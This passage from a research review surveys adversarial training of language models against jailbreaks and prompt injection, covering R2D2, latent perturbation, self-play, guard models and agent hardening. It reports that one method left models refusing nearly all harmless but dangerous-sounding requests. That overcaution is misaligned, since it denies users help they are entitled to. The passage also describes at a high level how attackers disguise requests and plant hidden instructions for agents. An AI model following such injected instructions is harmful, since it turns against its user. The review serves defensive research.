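The first loss term falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and the second falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

R2D2 starts each search from a stored prompt, an idea Mazeika and colleagues credit to the work on free adversarial training for images. On average, about 22 training steps pass before a stored prompt is used again. R2D2 then updates it with five search steps against the current weights before the model trains on it, so the model never trains on a stored prompt unchanged. The resets add variety to the stored prompts.

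R2D2's training run used 4,000 prompts, counting repeats. Generating each one from scratch would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, whereas the entire run took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs).

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the finished model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, which were among the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those where another language model writes and revises the prompt. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model without this training.

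Mazeika and colleagues note that an earlier attempt with a fixed set of harmful prompts gave negative results. That attempt differed from R2D2 in more than its schedule, so we can't tell from it how much of R2D2's robustness comes from updating the pool.

### Perturbing the model's internal representations

A cheaper way to get fresh examples is to attack the numbers inside the model instead of the text. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and each layer passes new lists to the next. These numbers can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them just as it does on pixels:

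minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ within ε of L(θ, h + δ, y) ]

Here h is the output of a chosen layer and y is the reply the model should give, such as a refusal. A few forward and backward passes can find a new δ for the current weights, so the program can run the attack at every training step. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier perturbed the layers of image networks in a similar way, and Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to word embeddings, the first vectors in the model.

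The drawback is that the perturbed internal state may not correspond to any prompt. ε limits how far the state can move, but nobody knows what value would cover the prompts an attacker could write. If ε is too small, training misses real attacks, and if it is too large, the model may learn to refuse in states that harmless prompts also produce.

The second problem may explain a result that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They found that LLM-LAT, a method of this kind, almost eliminated harmful replies. But the models also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest that merely sound dangerous. The share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for a Llama 3.1 model and from 94.8% to 55.2% for a Qwen2.5 model. This difference suggests that the outcome depends a lot on the model and the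 settings.

### Training attacker and defender together

Liu and colleagues' own method uses text attacks that a language model writes during training, with the same model acting as attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a request so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier then labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

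Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues compared this self-play with training the same model on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates on published sets of jailbreak prompts. The last is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

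| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

When the training data contained no ordinary conversations, attacks succeeded between a third and just over half as often after self-play as after training on fixed attacks, but both models became much less helpful. Adding ordinary conversations restored helpfulness but shrank self-play's advantage, which disappeared on DAN.

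The model trained on fixed attacks soon scored almost perfectly on them, and Liu and colleagues attribute its weaker results elsewhere to overfitting. Image models fit stored perturbations in the same way. However, self-play had 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its lead. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the two methods took about the same time with them.

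The prompts in this comparison were fixed, so it gives little evidence about attackers who adapt. Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, but compared the self-play model only with the original. The strongest attack, which is spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time against the self-play model, down from 76% against the original.

An attacker can also become stale. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its prompts used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts. A developer who keeps generating prompts with an attacker trained against a fixed defender would mostly get the same tactic in new wording.

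*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of new examples from the effect of new attack methods. It trains a guard model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The attacker disguises requests using a list of strategies that grows during training. All the variants below had the same budget and number of samples, and the figures are averages over nine sets of harmful prompts.

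| How the guard got its training examples | Harmful prompts it flagged |
|---|---|
| Generated once, with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| Generated during training, with a fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Generated during training, with a fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Generated during training, with a growing list that ignored the guard's responses | 91.7% |
| Generated during training, with a growing list that used the guard's responses | 95.0% |

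With the same 200 strategies, generating examples during training instead of beforehand raised the share of harmful prompts the guard flagged by 2.9 percentage points. Letting the strategies change in response to the guard added another 2.5 points. Together, these changes cut the share it missed from 10.4% to 5.0%. Qi and colleagues don't report a spread for these averages, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

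They also tested kinds of attack that they had left out of training. As the attacker's list grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26%. Against a guard trained with the original 50 strategies throughout, these attacks still succeeded 49% of the time.

### Repeated hardening against prompt injection

Language models increasingly work as agents that read web pages and emails and act for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in those pages or emails so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

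In that 2026 paper, the defences that did best on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could revise its injections. Adversarial training was also brittle when its examples covered too few attack strategies.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training an agent against injections. The attacker is a second language model that uses the agent's reaction to adjust its next injection within the same task. The agent, a Qwen3.5 model with nine billion weights, gets a positive reward only if it finishes the user's task without obeying an injection.

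| Training | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks, PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Fixed attacks, GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| Attacker trained alongside the agent | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| The same, plus earlier versions of both | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then safe demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

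With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, training on fixed attacks halved the success rate of those attacks but barely affected adaptive ones. Testing with fixed attacks alone would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement in robustness.

Training the attacker alongside the agent lowered adaptive attack success by only three points compared with the better fixed-attack run. Adding earlier versions of both models, an idea related to fictitious play, lowered it by another two. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated tests, but each row comes from one trained model, so another training run might change them.

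The final step produced by far the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues used the trained attackers against two stronger language models, kept 5,760 runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate them. An updated attacker was still useful because it supplied the situations for these demonstrations, but the agent seems to have benefited less from exposure to attacks that currently work than from examples of how to respond to them.

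The adaptive attacker in these tests changed its injections during a task, but its weights were the same for every agent. The 0.2% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker trained specifically against the final agent would succeed. The retrained KataGo had also resisted its original attacker until that attacker was trained against it.

OpenAI uses a similar cycle to test the agent in its Atlas web browser, a product already in use (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator returns a full record of what the agent would do, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. The attacker revises the injection several times before producing a final version.

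When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains an updated agent, prioritizing attacks that currently work. The company also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and adds techniques it sees real attackers use. One cycle had already produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users.

This schedule depends on what the attacker finds rather than on a fixed number of epochs. It resembles Baluja and Fischer's untested proposal to train a new attack when the old one stops working. OpenAI's account shows that a developer can run this cycle in practice, but not how much protection the cycle adds, because it gives no success rates from before or after the update.

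### Attacks without an agreed ε

The three-way test used for images also works for text. A developer can compare a model's responses to stored prompts, new prompts from the same attacker, and prompts from a different kind of attack. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the other three parts.

The min-max objective needs a set of permitted inputs, but there is no agreed set for prompts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that image attacks make small changes that preserve an input's meaning, while an attack prompt can be any text. Training against such prompts restricts what the model will write, whereas training against small perturbations makes its answers more stable around each input.

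Without an ε, attacks have no common scale of strength. Even among word-substitution attacks, success depends heavily on the rules for what can be changed. Against the same ordinarily trained IMDB classifier, A2T succeeded 42.9% of the time and TextFooler 85.0%. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low rates to its strict limits on changes in meaning. Looser rules find more errors, but some of these may be texts whose correct label has changed. For images, a small enough ε avoids this problem, so a program can generate examples without anyone checking them.

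Resistance to one attack is also a weaker sign of resistance to others for text than for images. R2D2 made a model very resistant to GCG but helped less against attacks that work differently. Running the same attack more often updates only the prompts, so a developer of a language model also has to update the kinds of attack.

No study seems to have varied only the refresh interval for a language model's attack prompts, so Bhat and colleagues' experiment on MNIST has no known counterpart for language models.

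*Self-Evolving Defense* points out that a released model stays the same until its next update, while attackers keep learning from their failed attempts. The model can therefore become easier to attack even if every training example was fresh.
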